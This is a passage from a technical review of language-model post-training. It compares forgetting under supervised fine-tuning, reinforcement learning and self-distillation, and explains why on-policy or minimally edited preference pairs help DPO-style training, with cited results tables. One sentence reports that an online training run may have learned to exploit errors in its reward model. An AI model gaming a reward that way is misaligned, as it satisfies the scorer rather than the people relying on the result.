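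Across all these runs, forgetting followed a single curve when plotted against KL(old ‖ new) measured on the digit task, whichever method or labels had produced the model. The curve accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting (R² = 0.96). KL(new ‖ old) fit almost as well (R² = 0.93). For the language models, KL(old ‖ new) on the new task gave a weaker fit (R² = 0.71), which the researchers attribute to noisy estimates.

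The researchers also tested whether the shift causes the forgetting, which the curve alone would not prove, by changing the shift while keeping the algorithm the same. In the digit task, they could calculate the nearest perfectly accurate distribution for every image, so they drew SFT labels from it. The network trained on these labels forgot less than the one trained with reinforcement learning. In another test, SFT on the outputs of a model trained with reinforcement learning matched that model's trade-off between learning and forgetting. The distribution that the model trains towards therefore seems to matter more than the algorithm.

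Reinforcement learning also differs from SFT in lowering the probability of wrong answers. Shenfeld and colleagues tested whether this mattered with two more methods on the chemistry task. The first trained only on correct answers sampled from the current model, and it caused as little forgetting as GRPO. The second trained on fixed pairs of right and wrong answers from outside sources, and it caused about as much forgetting as SFT. The reduced forgetting therefore came from training on the model's own current samples, whether or not the training used wrong answers.

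A small shift in outputs is a better reason to expect a model to keep its abilities than a small change in weights. In the digit task, the size of the weight change predicted forgetting poorly, with an R-squared between 0.34 and 0.58 depending on the measure. Some networks changed a lot without forgetting, and others forgot after small changes. These results revise part of the original case for training on corrections, made by Chen, Scheurer and colleagues in 2023, that a correction helps because the model's weights need less adjustment.

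SFT often changes the weights more than reinforcement learning does. *Mitigating Forgetting Between Supervised and Reinforcement Learning Yields Stronger Reasoners* (2025) reports much larger changes from SFT in every layer and suggests that they overwrite what reinforcement learning had taught the model. But the two methods also lead to different outputs, so this comparison cannot show that the size of the weight change causes the forgetting.

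### Why the KL account is incomplete

In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) also found that models forget less with reinforcement learning than with SFT, but they found a weaker link between forgetting and KL. They trained Llama and Qwen models of one to eight billion weights on instruction following (IFEval), general knowledge (MMLU) or an arithmetic puzzle (Countdown). They compared GRPO with two kinds of SFT. Ordinary SFT used correct answers from a much larger Llama model. "Self-SFT" used correct answers the model itself had written before training.

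They measured KL(old ‖ new) on the new task for the two smallest models. The table shows the average drop in performance on other tasks, in percentage points, with the KL in brackets.

| Model and training | IFEval | MMLU | Countdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, Self-SFT | 6.9 (52.4) | 34.6 (39.3) | 25.3 (797) |
| Llama 1B, SFT | 26.2 (61.1) | 28.9 (48.4) | 24.2 (1,255) |
| Llama 1B, GRPO | 1.6 (2.6) | 0.3 (4.1) | −0.6 (71) |
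| Qwen 1.5B, Self-SFT | 3.0 (25.0) | 14.0 (3.0) | 19.5 (896) |
| Qwen 1.5B, SFT | 6.2 (47.8) | 11.9 (9.2) | 29.5 (847) |
| Qwen 1.5B, GRPO | 0.6 (1.5) | 0.5 (0.4) | 0.9 (35) |

KL separated GRPO from SFT much better than it ranked the two kinds of SFT. GRPO had the smallest KL and the least forgetting in every column, but between the two kinds of SFT, the model with the larger KL forgot less in four of six cases. The overall correlation between KL and forgetting was 0.52, or about 0.27 when squared, well below the 0.71 in *RL's Razor*. That comparison is a little unfair because KL values are far larger on Countdown than on the other tasks, and pooling the tasks obscures any pattern within each one.

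The Self-SFT results are also surprising because the method trains on the filtered samples of the derivation, so its target should have been as near as possible. A likely explanation is that the model saw at most five fixed answers per prompt. Repeated training on them keeps raising the probability of those particular texts, even after the model can solve the problem. Fresh samples do not have this effect on a prompt that the model always solves, because the gradient of the log-probability averages to zero over the model's own current outputs.

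Chen and colleagues tested how fresh the samples must be. When they generated new answers at the start of each pass through the data, SFT on those answers matched or exceeded the accuracy of ordinary SFT, with little or no forgetting. SFT on answers saved from a GRPO run produced slightly smaller gains and slightly more forgetting than GRPO itself. Developers can therefore get much of the benefit without sampling at every step. Removing GRPO's KL penalty made little difference, except when Llama models learned instruction following.

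The researchers also offer an explanation for why training on the model's own samples protects old abilities. In theory, reinforcement learning should cause more forgetting than SFT, because SFT pushes a model to cover every kind of answer in the target, while reinforcement learning lets it settle on one.

A simulation with bell curves shows when this reasoning fails. The target has one hump for old knowledge and another for the new task. If the policy has only one hump, that hump must move away from the old knowledge to reach the new task. The policy then lost 0.64 of its overlap with the old hump under the SFT-like method and 0.70 under the method resembling reinforcement learning. If the policy starts with two humps, the method resembling reinforcement learning can slide the spare hump towards the new task and leave the other almost unchanged. The SFT-like method stretches the spare hump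 and also draws probability from the old one, and the policy lost 0.12 of the overlap.

Chen and colleagues argue that language models resemble the second case because they already have many kinds of behavior. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) supports this by proving that the disturbance to the old hump is exponentially small when the humps are well separated, although the proof uses a target that explicitly includes the old behavior. In the simulation, the protection weakened as the new task moved further away, and the method resembling reinforcement learning began to cause forgetting too.

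### Building a nearby target from demonstrations

Reinforcement learning needs a way to score answers and a model that sometimes succeeds. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) instead made a nearby target from expert demonstrations. They used on-policy distillation, with two copies of the same model as student and teacher. The student answers a prompt without help. The teacher receives the same prompt together with an expert's demonstration, and assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens at each point in the student's answer. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

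The method relies on the teacher using the demonstration without copying it. On a tool-use task, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved 42% of the problems alone and 100% with a suitable demonstration in the prompt. The teacher's KL(new ‖ old) was 0.68 nats, compared with 1.26 for a model after SFT on the demonstrations. These two KL values are safer to compare with each other than to treat as totals. If the 42% is the success rate of random samples, the formula above requires a shift of at least 0.87 nats for perfect accuracy, which is more than the teacher's 0.68.

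The researchers then trained one model on chemistry, tool use and medical questions in turn. With self-distillation, the model kept each skill while learning the next, but with SFT it lost earlier skills as soon as the task changed. Self-distillation also taught new facts better. After training on questions about natural disasters in 2025, the model answered 98% of indirect questions correctly, compared with 80% after SFT. On tool use, training on fresh samples again worked better than training on a fixed set of the same teacher's outputs.

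This extra sampling takes about 2.5 times the computation of SFT and four times as long. The method also depends on the model's ability to learn from an example in its prompt. On chemistry, it beat SFT by seven points with a 14-billion-parameter model and by four points with a 7-billion-parameter model, but did worse than SFT with a 3-billion-parameter model.

### Challenges from 2026

The comparison with SFT depends heavily on how gently the model trains. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (Joshi, Srebro and Malach, 2026) repeats several of these experiments with different learning rates and batch sizes. On tool use, gentler SFT settings lowered accuracy on the new task by one point but left accuracy on older tasks nine points higher. The paper also retests the case where Chen and colleagues found the most forgetting from SFT, a Llama model with eight billion weights trained on MMLU. With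 other settings, SFT matched GRPO's accuracy on MMLU and lost almost no accuracy on other tasks.

Joshi and colleagues then chose the settings for both SFT and self-distillation by adding the gain on the new task to the change on older ones. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B, in percentage points:

| New task | SFT: gain | SFT: loss on older tasks | Self-distillation: gain | Self-distillation: loss on older tasks |
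|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 34.6 | 1.4 | 37.0 | 3.2 |
| Tool use | 28.5 | 2.7 | 28.5 | 2.1 |
| US bar exam | 23.3 | 9.9 | 26.7 | 5.4 |

SFT was competitive on two tasks and clearly worse on the third. Self-distillation also tolerated a wider range of learning rates. The criticism applies most strongly to studies that chose SFT settings only by performance on the new task, as the self-distillation study did. It applies less to *RL's Razor*, which compared the best trade-offs from a range of settings.

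These results show that a model can sometimes learn from outside demonstrations without forgetting much. They are consistent with the link between KL and forgetting, since gentler training may also shift the outputs less. They add to the evidence against the amount of weight change as an explanation, because total weight change did not distinguish the runs that forgot catastrophically from the others.

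Forgetting after SFT remains common. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that fine-tuned models scored an average of 33.2 points lower on general abilities than the models they started from. The source of the demonstrations also matters. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), a Qwen model and a Gemma model were both trained on a larger Qwen model's answers, and the Gemma model forgot much more broadly. The paper's explanation is that the answers were more compatible with the Qwen student, which fits the idea that nearer targets cause less forgetting.

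Training on the model's own samples does not always prevent forgetting. In *Denser ≠ Better*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics, science, tool use and coding in turn, using a form of self-distillation in which the teacher sees extra information such as a correct solution. The model's mathematics score rose from 33% to 56% after the first stage, then fell to 34% by the end. Its tool-use score was 49% before any training and 10% at the end. A model trained with GRPO learned more slowly but ended with higher scores than the original model in every category.

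Their explanation extends the derivation of the nearest distribution. Let $P$ be the policy that the teacher's probabilities produce, and let $Q$ be the nearest policy to the original model with the same success rate. Then

$$\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, \pi_0) - \mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, \pi_0) = \mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) \geq 0$$

The right-hand side is the part of the shift that was not needed to reach the success rate. It can come from the teacher's formatting habits or its choice among several good methods. Although the model writes the training answers, the teacher's preferences determine the result of training. On this view, the study is evidence against relying on the model's own samples, but it supports the importance of KL(new ‖ old).

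A more direct challenge concerns which prompts researchers use to measure the shift. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained models that handle images and text on five recent tasks in sequence. With GRPO, a four-billion-weight model averaged 59% on each task just after learning it but only 48% at the end. With SFT, the average fell further, from 63% to 40%. Adding a KL penalty on the current task slowed learning and did not reliably improve the final scores across model sizes.

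Luo and colleagues argue that the relevant quantity is KL(old ‖ new) on the earlier tasks. They prove that the loss on an earlier task cannot exceed a limit that grows with the square root of this KL. KL on a new task is a useful substitute only if the new task resembles the old ones. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal had preferred to measure KL on the new task because nobody can list everything a large model can already do.

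Luo and colleagues penalised changes to the weights that had changed most during earlier training, to preserve performance on earlier tasks without storing their data. Final accuracy was 67%, compared with 56% for GSPO, a variant of GRPO. Protecting the same number of randomly chosen weights left accuracy at 56%. So it may matter which weights change, even though the total size of the change predicts little.

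Even KL measured on earlier tasks can wrongly rank models by how much they forget. Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, fine-tuned a three-billion-weight Qwen model on science questions and then trained it further with reinforcement learning. The final model retained more of its earlier abilities than the SFT model, although its KL(old ‖ new) on the retention tasks was larger. This is consistent with the limit proved by Luo and colleagues, because a large KL allows forgetting but doesn't require it. A model can change its wording a lot and still give correct answers. The result comes from one model and one new task, but it is a counterexample to the rule that a smaller KL always means less forgetting.

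### The cost of staying close

A method can preserve old abilities but teach the new task less well. In experiments by Chen, Razin and colleagues, ordinary SFT improved instruction following by 25 points in the larger Llama model and 24 in the larger Qwen model, while GRPO improved it by 18 and 17. SFT also caused more forgetting, so the better choice depends on whether the developer needs a specialist or a model that keeps its general abilities.

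The derivation has the same limitation, because filtering keeps the old proportions among correct answers, whatever their quality. In the earlier example, trial and error still produces a fifth of the solutions after training, even if algebra would work better on harder problems. Filtering also keeps right answers reached by faulty reasoning, and it cannot add a good method that the model never produces.

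Self-distillation can add new information through a demonstration, but it remains biased towards the model's existing habits. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues found it difficult to get a model to write out its reasoning with this method if the model did not already do so.

Models that already reason at length can get worse. In *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026) trained five such models on the probabilities of a teacher that had been given full solutions to mathematics problems. All five then scored lower on competition problems, by 0.8 to 6.4 points. A teacher that has the solution has little need to recheck a step or go back, and the trained models checked their work and changed direction less often, though both help when the solution is unknown.

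## Why comparisons of the model's own samples are informative

Training on the model's own samples can protect old abilities, and developers also expect it to teach the new task better. For preference pairs, the argument is that a comparison helps most when it concerns answers the model actually gives. Closeness here means that both answers are likely under the current policy, whether or not they resemble each other.

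Suppose a judge prefers "Four hundred and eight, by the distributive law" to "Four hundred and nine, by the distributive law". The invented model from the multiplication example gives the correct sentence about three times in a billion. If training makes that sentence a thousand times more likely, the model still gives it only about three times in a million, and it still writes "The answer is 418" in 18% of its attempts. Now suppose the judge prefers the worked answer, which the model gives 9% of the time, to "The answer is 418". If training moves half of the wrong answer's probability to the worked answer, accuracy rises by 9 percentage points.

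Training on the unlikely pair may still help, because the same weights produce every answer. Learning to prefer 408 to 409 in one sentence may make 408 more likely in others. That benefit depends on how the model generalises, whereas a comparison between common answers applies directly to what the model writes.

### Coverage

A good answer also has to appear in the data before a comparison can favour it. Coverage describes how well the sampled answers include those the ideal policy would give. One common measure, for an ideal policy $\pi^*$ and a distribution $\mu$ that supplies the samples, is

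$$C = \max_{y} \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\mu(y \mid x)}$$

A small $C$ means good coverage. Suppose the ideal policy gives one good answer 90% of the time, the model gives it with probability $p$, and all other answers are worse. Two independent samples from the model contain both the good answer and a worse one with probability $2p(1-p)$.

| Probability of the good answer | Useful pairs per 1,000 | $C$ |
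|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 2 | 900 |
| 0.01 | 20 | 90 |
| 0.1 | 180 | 9 |
| 0.5 | 500 | 1.8 |
| 0.9 | 180 | 1 |

If a developer samples all the pairs before training, about 2 in 1,000 are useful, meaning they contain both the good answer and a worse one, and this stays true even if the model later improves. If the developer samples new pairs once training has raised the good answer's probability to 0.1, about 180 in 1,000 are useful. The number falls when the model gives the good answer most of the time, because many pairs then contain it twice.

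### What fixed pairs leave undetermined

In *The Importance of Online Data*, Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) proved that when all the labeled pairs come from the reference model, DPO needs global coverage to reach the ideal policy, while local coverage is enough for reinforcement learning with a reward model. Global coverage means that $C$ stays below some limit whichever policy replaces $\pi^*$, so the reference model must give every possible answer at least some minimum probability. Local coverage requires a limit only for policies within a certain KL(new ‖ old) of the reference model.

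A simplified version of the counterexample has three possible answers. The reference model sometimes gives A and B but never C, and the ideal policy gives A 60% of the time and B 40%. Another policy gives A 54% of the time, B 36% and C 10%. Both policies have the same ratio of A to B, so they have the same DPO loss on every pair of A and B. The data has no comparisons that include C, so the loss doesn't penalize the second policy for giving C, even if C is gibberish.

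Reinforcement learning avoids this because it samples from the current policy. About one sample in ten would be C, and the KL penalty on those samples would be infinite. If the reference model gave C one time in a billion instead of never, C would still add 1.8 nats to the KL.

Real language models give every string of tokens some probability, so global coverage always holds in theory, but the limit is too large to be useful. The textbook answer to the multiplication prompt alone puts it above 300 million. Local coverage can be poor too, because a policy with a modest average KL may still make a few answers far more likely than they were.

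The fresh samples in this argument need no new labels, since they are used only to measure how far the policy has drifted. Song and colleagues used this idea in hybrid preference optimization (HyPO), which applies the DPO loss to fixed labeled pairs and a KL penalty to unlabeled samples from the current model. On summaries of Reddit posts, HyPO had a higher win rate than DPO and a smaller KL divergence from the reference model.

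### How coverage improves during training

Song and colleagues treated coverage as fixed. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, studied how it changes when the model keeps producing new pairs. Their main analysis describes each answer by a list of numbers, its features $\phi(x,y)$, and considers policies of the form

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\big(\theta^\top \phi(x,y)\big)$$

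where $\pi_0$ is the starting model. Training can change only $\theta$, the weight on each feature. The analysis assumes that the judge follows the Bradley–Terry rule exactly, that some $\theta^*$ within a distance $R$ of the start gives the ideal policy, and that the ideal policy's answers vary in every feature. It also needs a mild condition on how coverage changes with distance from $\theta^*$.

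Coverage here is measured over features of answers, not single answers. $C$ is the largest ratio of a feature combination's variation under the ideal policy to its variation under the sampling policy, over all feature combinations and all sampling policies within distance $R$ of the ideal one. If the ideal policy's answers range from blunt to polite and the model is nearly always blunt, we can learn little from its samples about the value of politeness. In the worst case, $C$ grows exponentially with $R$.

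The algorithm is a plain form of on-policy DPO:

1. Sample a batch of prompts and two answers to each from the current policy.
2. Ask the judge which answer is better.
3. Fit a new policy to this batch with the DPO loss, keeping the original model as the reference.
4. Repeat from the new policy.

If the batch is large enough, the new policy is very likely to be closer to the ideal one. Its samples therefore give better coverage, so another batch of the same size leaves a smaller error. The error shrinks by a constant factor each round until it reaches a minimum set by the batch size. With fixed pairs, every additional pair is still drawn from the starting model, whose coverage is poor.

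To bring the distance from $\theta^*$ below $\varepsilon$, the two approaches need roughly these numbers of pairs, leaving out constants, some logarithms and the number of features:

$$n_{\text{fixed}} \gtrsim \frac{C}{\varepsilon^2}, \qquad n_{\text{fresh}} \approx \max\!\left(\frac{R^2}{\varepsilon^2},\; C \log\frac{R}{\varepsilon}\right)$$

The cost of poor coverage therefore grows with $1/\varepsilon^2$ for fixed pairs but only with $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ for fresh ones. The total for fresh pairs still contains a $1/\varepsilon^2$ term, but that term does not involve $C$. With $C = 10{,}000$ and $R = 5$, the formulas give these numbers:

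| Target error | Fixed pairs | Fresh pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1,000,000 | 39,000 |
| 0.01 | 100,000,000 | 250,000 |

The figure for fixed pairs is a worst case over possible tasks and starting models, so it does not apply to every dataset.

Fresh sampling is still hard to start. Both approaches need about $C$ pairs before they learn anything reliable, and for fresh sampling the first batch must be that large. If the good answer has a probability of 0.001, a batch of 100 pairs has an 82% chance of containing no useful comparison. The model that generates the second batch would then be no better than the one that generated the first. Kim and colleagues show that under a stronger assumption about coverage, the batches can shrink after a large first one, with another large batch at the end for precision.

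The paper also proposes a way around poor coverage. Half of the pairs in each batch come from the current policy and half from a fixed distribution, computed before training so that its answers vary widely in every feature. Two rounds are then enough, and the number of pairs no longer depends on $C$. The fixed half may consist of answers the model would almost never write. They are still informative because the analysis assumes that a feature is worth the same in every answer, so what is learned from unusual answers applies fully to ordinary ones, though real models generalise less reliably. Computing the fixed distribution also requires solving an optimization problem over all possible answers to each prompt, and the paper's experiments do not include the method.

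The first experiment to test on-policy DPO trained Pythia-1.4B, a small open model, to summarise Reddit posts. One version trained for five rounds with new samples each time, and the other made five passes over the samples from the first round. The version with new samples kept improving, while the other stopped improving early and got worse after its first pass. Both versions learned only from the model's own answers, so the experiment shows that recent samples help but does not test whether another model's answers would do worse.

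In the second experiment, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's length-corrected win rate against GPT-4 Turbo was 32.0% before training. Three passes over fixed data raised this to 41.3%. On-policy DPO reached 39.8%, 43.2% and 45.4% after one, two and three rounds. But the on-policy versions used new labels in every round, so neither experiment tests the prediction that training on fresh pairs requires fewer labels in total.

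Repeated rounds can narrow the policy too far if the reference model is also updated each round. Each round then further rewards the same high-scoring answers, and in the limit the policy gives only the single best-scoring answer. Kim and colleagues saw a mild sign of this with REBEL, an existing method that resets its reference each round. Its win rate peaked at 43.8% in the third round and fell to 42.9% by the fifth.

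### The experiments of 2024

The theory followed a debate in 2024 over whether DPO on a fixed set of pairs could replace reinforcement learning. In *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had the current model write two answers to each prompt, asked another language model to choose between them, and immediately updated the current model on that choice. They tried this with DPO and two similar losses, and human judges preferred the online versions to the offline versions about 66% of the time on average. The online versions used new labels as well as new answers, so either could have caused the improvement.

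Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) largely separated the two in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*. They used IPO, a relative of DPO with a squared loss, on four public datasets. The offline version trained on the human-labeled pairs. For the online version, they trained a preference model on those pairs and used it to label new samples, so it had no additional human judgments. The online version still did better at most levels of KL divergence from the starting model, and its best scores were higher on all four datasets, though only slightly on two.

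Tang and colleagues found that neither greater coverage, meaning more variety in the data's answers, nor better answers convincingly explained the gap between online and offline training. Offline training did improve when its answer pairs came from a distribution close to the starting model's. That improvement is hard to explain by variety alone, but it fits the idea that comparisons should concern answers the model is likely to give.

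They also found that the offline policies were better than the online ones at telling which answer in a pair was preferred, but wrote worse answers. Across the models they trained, the two skills were only weakly correlated. So a model can learn to rank answers from other sources without learning much about how to improve its own.

In *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) studied when fresh samples matter. They designed tasks that scored answers only by length, which let them control how likely the model was to produce the best answers before training. The best answers were the shortest ones in one task, which the model rarely wrote, and those of average length in another, which it already wrote often. They also varied how many answers the model sampled before each set of updates. With larger batches, more updates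 used answers from an outdated version of the model.

Fresher samples led to faster learning and better final scores when short answers were best, but made little difference when answers of average length were best. Results were similar in an artificial problem with ten-token answers and a known score for each token. Fresher samples also helped a 1.4-billion-parameter model on AlpacaFarm, a benchmark of ordinary instructions. Some reuse of samples was harmless or even useful. When the model trained on its best samples, two updates per sample worked better than one.

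Fresh sampling therefore helps most when good answers are rare but the model can still produce them. If they are common, a fixed set is enough, and if they are too rare, the first batch will contain none.

### Lowering the probability of bad answers

Tajwar and colleagues also tested whether training should make bad answers less likely, by comparing DPO with supervised fine-tuning on only the chosen answers. DPO did much better when the best answers were unlikely at first, and about equally well when they were common. It also did better on AlpacaFarm and on UltraFeedback, a larger public collection of other models' answers. Combining DPO with fresh samples worked best on the length tasks where good answers were rare, beating on-policy reinforcement learning.

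The three candidates after "The answer is" show why the combination is useful. Suppose a grader marks 418, the most common wrong number, as wrong, and training lowers its probability to 0.1. The softmax divides the freed probability among the other candidates in proportion to their existing probabilities, so nearly all of it goes to the other wrong number.

| | 418 | 398 | 408 |
|---|---|---|---|
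| Start | 0.500 | 0.498 | 0.002 |
| Lower 418 | 0.100 | 0.896 | 0.004 |
| Lower 398 | 0.869 | 0.100 | 0.031 |
| Lower 418 | 0.100 | 0.686 | 0.214 |
| Lower 398 | 0.286 | 0.100 | 0.614 |

If training used only the first batch's judgments of 418, the model would end up answering 398. New samples show which mistake has become most common, and each correction makes the correct number more likely. A real model has far more than three candidate answers, so probability removed from one wrong answer can keep shifting to others for a long time. A judge who only compares answers also cannot start the process if both are equally wrong.

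Lowering the probability of an answer the model never gives frees almost no probability for other answers. This suggests that the rejected answer in a pair should come from the model itself, even if the chosen one does not.

### Which of the two answers should be the model's own

Yan, Miao and colleagues (*3D-Properties*, 2024) tried all four combinations of on-policy and off-policy chosen and rejected answers with two sizes of Baichuan2, a Chinese and English model. For on-policy answers, the model wrote eight solutions to each problem from the MATH dataset, and GPT-4 picked the best and the worst, which gave 5,826 pairs. The off-policy chosen answers were the dataset's own solutions, and the off-policy rejected ones came from Qwen1.5-7B, a fairly weak model. GPT-4 then graded each trained model's solutions from 1 to 5. The table gives the percentage with full marks, averaged over two sets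 of problems.

| Chosen answer | Rejected answer | 13B model | 33B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | No training | 32.2 | 44.5 |
| Own | Own | 37.1 | 47.5 |
| Dataset | Own | 32.9 | 44.2 |
| Own | Qwen | 28.3 | 44.5 |
| Dataset | Qwen | 26.8 | 46.6 |

On the smaller model, both combinations that used its own rejected answers beat both that used Qwen's by at least 4.5 points. The larger model did not show this pattern. Pairs in which both answers came from outside scored within a point of pairs in which both came from the model, and chance could produce a difference of about that size with the 2,000 problems in the main test set. The sources also differed in quality and style, so even the clear result on the smaller model does not isolate the effect of who wrote the answers.

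Yan and colleagues explain their results by how fast the rejected answer's probability falls. The slope of the DPO loss with respect to the rejected answer's probability is larger than the slope for the chosen answer by a factor of $\pi_\theta(y_c)/\pi_\theta(y_r)$. If the rejected answer is already unlikely, its probability soon falls to almost nothing, and training then mainly suppresses it further and does little to raise the chosen answer's probability. In line with this, the rejected answers lost probability most slowly when both answers were the model's own. But the factor partly reflects the choice of scale, because the two slopes are equal in size when taken with respect to log-probabilities, as in the gradient from the original DPO paper.

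*CROCO* (Zhang, Basirat and Elliott, 2026) changed the source of both the chosen and rejected answers at once. The study trained EuroLLM-9B on preference pairs in seven languages. EuroLLM wrote 64 answers to each prompt, and a reward model scored them. The best became the chosen answer, and one about two standard deviations below the average score became the rejected answer. The study then trained EuroLLM on pairs built the same way from the answers of aya-3B, a smaller model. The table shows how many points EuroLLM's average score on language tests changed when it trained on all seven languages together.

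| Language | EuroLLM's own answers | Answers from aya-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Danish | +1.1 | +1.7 |
| German | +1.2 | +0.5 |
| English | +0.3 | −0.4 |
| Spanish | +0.9 | +0.3 |
| French | +0.8 | +0.1 |
| Italian | −1.3 | −0.1 |
| Dutch | 0.0 | −0.7 |
| Average | +0.4 | +0.2 |

EuroLLM's own answers worked better than aya-3B's in five languages, by 0.6 or 0.7 points each, but worse in Danish and Italian. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the source of the answers matters and their quality does not. The experiment cannot support that conclusion, because the reward model also scored aya-3B's answers lower in every language. A better test would use a generator at least as good as EuroLLM. Pairs from stronger models do sometimes work better than a model's own.

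Fresher samples did not help in this study. On Danish tests, DPO on a fixed set of EuroLLM's answers gained about 0.6 points, while an online version that kept sampling new answers stayed within 0.2 points of the starting score. The researchers suspect that the online version learned to exploit errors in the reward model. They call the result only suggestive because it covers one language and the online version had 16 answers per prompt instead of 64.

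The study also offers some evidence that the comparison itself matters. Supervised fine-tuning on only aya-3B's own best answers, using all seven languages, lowered its scores by 4.5 to 10.5 points in each language, while DPO on pairs of its own answers changed them by at most 0.6 points. But fine-tuning used a learning rate 40 times as high as DPO did, and gentler settings can greatly reduce such losses, so the learning rate may explain part of the difference.

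### Reweighting pairs from other models

Sampling and labeling new answers costs money, so Zhou, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *WPO*, proposed weighted preference optimization to get some of the benefit from existing labeled pairs. The method multiplies each pair's DPO loss by the product of the current model's probabilities for the two answers. This weights each pair in proportion to how often it would appear if a developer sampled pairs from the current model indefinitely and kept only those already in the dataset.

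For long answers, the raw product is far too small and uneven to use as a weight, so Zhou and colleagues replace each answer's probability with the geometric mean of its token probabilities, which is one divided by its perplexity. In the multiplication example, the worked answer paired with "The answer is 418" gets a weight of about 0.53. A pair of textbook sentences, each with a perplexity of 11.8, gets 0.007.

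A further adjustment allows for prompts on which the model is unsure, where even its own samples have low probabilities. It divides each token's probability by the average probability of a token sampled at that position:

$$w = \left(\prod_{t=1}^{n} \frac{p_t(y_t)}{\sum_v p_t(v)^2}\right)^{1/n}$$

Here $n$ is the number of tokens in the answer, $p_t(v)$ is the probability that the model gives token $v$ at position $t$, and the sum runs over the vocabulary. After "The answer is", the denominator is about 0.5, so "418" contributes a factor close to 1 and "408" a factor of 0.004. The training step treats the weights as constants, so the model cannot lower its loss just by making the pairs less likely.

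Zhou and colleagues tested this on about 63,000 UltraFeedback pairs from other models. The figures are length-controlled win rates against GPT-4 Turbo.

| | Mistral 7B | Llama-3-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 9.5 | 26.0 |
| DPO | 20.6 | 28.2 |
| WPO | 24.4 | 33.8 |

On Mistral, weighting without the adjustment gave 22.0%, so the adjustment accounted for more than half of the gain over DPO. Llama did slightly worse after WPO than after DPO on a set of six knowledge and reasoning tests, averaging 70.2 compared with 71.6.

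Reweighting cannot add answers that the dataset lacks, and it gives little weight to good answers that the model rarely writes, although the model may learn the most from those. The researchers' tests suggest that this underweighting is a real problem. Weighting pairs only by the likelihood of the rejected answer worked about as well as the full method, while weighting them only by the likelihood of the chosen answer usually worked worse than plain DPO.

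Zhou and colleagues also compared sources of data, using WPO throughout. Mistral did slightly better when trained on other models' answers, while Llama did slightly better when trained on its own. They attribute the difference to the poor quality of Mistral's initial answers. Both models did best with a mixture of their own samples and answers from GPT-4 Turbo.

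## Pairs that differ only by a small edit

Two samples from the same model can differ in length, tone, structure and content at once. A judge's preference is a single label, so it doesn't show which difference led to it. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem. One remedy is to build pairs that differ only on the point at issue, usually by editing one answer to produce the other. Closeness here means that the two answers are similar to each other, whether or not the model is likely to write either one.

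Suppose a user asks for the capital of Australia and a judge compares these two answers:

- Chosen: "Great question! It's Canberra, where parliament has met since 1927."
- Rejected: "The capital is Sydney, in the south-east."

The chosen answer names the right city, but it is also longer and friendlier, and it includes a date. DPO rewards all of these differences equally. With $\beta = 0.1$, making either the opening word "Great" or the word "Canberra" ten times as likely adds 0.23 to the chosen answer's implied score.

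An irrelevant feature averages out over many pairs if it is as common in rejected answers as in chosen ones, although the model then needs more data. A feature that judges favour even slightly does not average out. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of antithesis in research writing, points out that preference training can turn a slight bias into a strong habit. The researchers tested whether reward models score antithesis higher. Ordinary preference pairs could not isolate it, so they scored sentences with and without the contrasting clause. Deleting the clause also shortens the sentence, so they added a version with a plain clause of almost the same length.

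### What cancels in the DPO update

Now suppose the pair is "The capital is Canberra, in the south-east" and "The capital is Sydney, in the south-east". The direction of the DPO update splits into sums over the tokens of each answer:

$$\nabla_\theta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)} = \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_{c,t} \mid x, y_{c,<t}) - \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_{r,t} \mid x, y_{r,<t})$$

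The shared opening, "The capital is", cancels because it appears in both sums after the same context, as in the earlier pair about 408 and 418.

At the city name, the context is still the same but the tokens differ. Both gradients on the raw scores contain $-p_j$ for every token $j$, so these terms cancel too. This leaves $+1$ for "Canberra", $-1$ for "Sydney" and 0 for every other token, however likely each city was.

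The updates to the closing words, "in the south-east", cancel only in part, because the words follow different cities. If "in" has a probability of 0.70 after "Canberra," and 0.75 after "Sydney,", training raises its raw score with strength 0.30 after "Canberra," and lowers it with strength 0.25 after "Sydney,". The two contexts are similar, so the changes to the weights should largely offset each other. They offset less when the edit changes what the rest of the answer means.

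Supervised fine-tuning on the corrected sentence has no such cancellation. It pushes up every word, including the ones that were already right.

### Revised answers against three other kinds of pair

In *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024) tested whether models learn more from edited pairs. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on four sets of pairs built from the same 32,000 UltraFeedback prompts. For their method, Contrastive Learning from AI Revisions (CLAIR), Llama wrote an answer and GPT-4 Turbo revised it. They told GPT-4 Turbo to act as a teacher who minimally improves a student's work, making it clearer, more correct and more engaging, and to copy everything that needed no correction. They used the revision as the chosen answer and the original as the rejected one.

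| Data set | Chosen answer | Rejected answer | Shared tokens | Edit distance | Best gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revised own answers (CLAIR) | GPT-4 Turbo's revision | Llama's answer | 43% | 1,108 | 7.65 |
| Judged own answers | Better of two by Llama | Worse of two by Llama | 39% | 1,258 | 4.65 |
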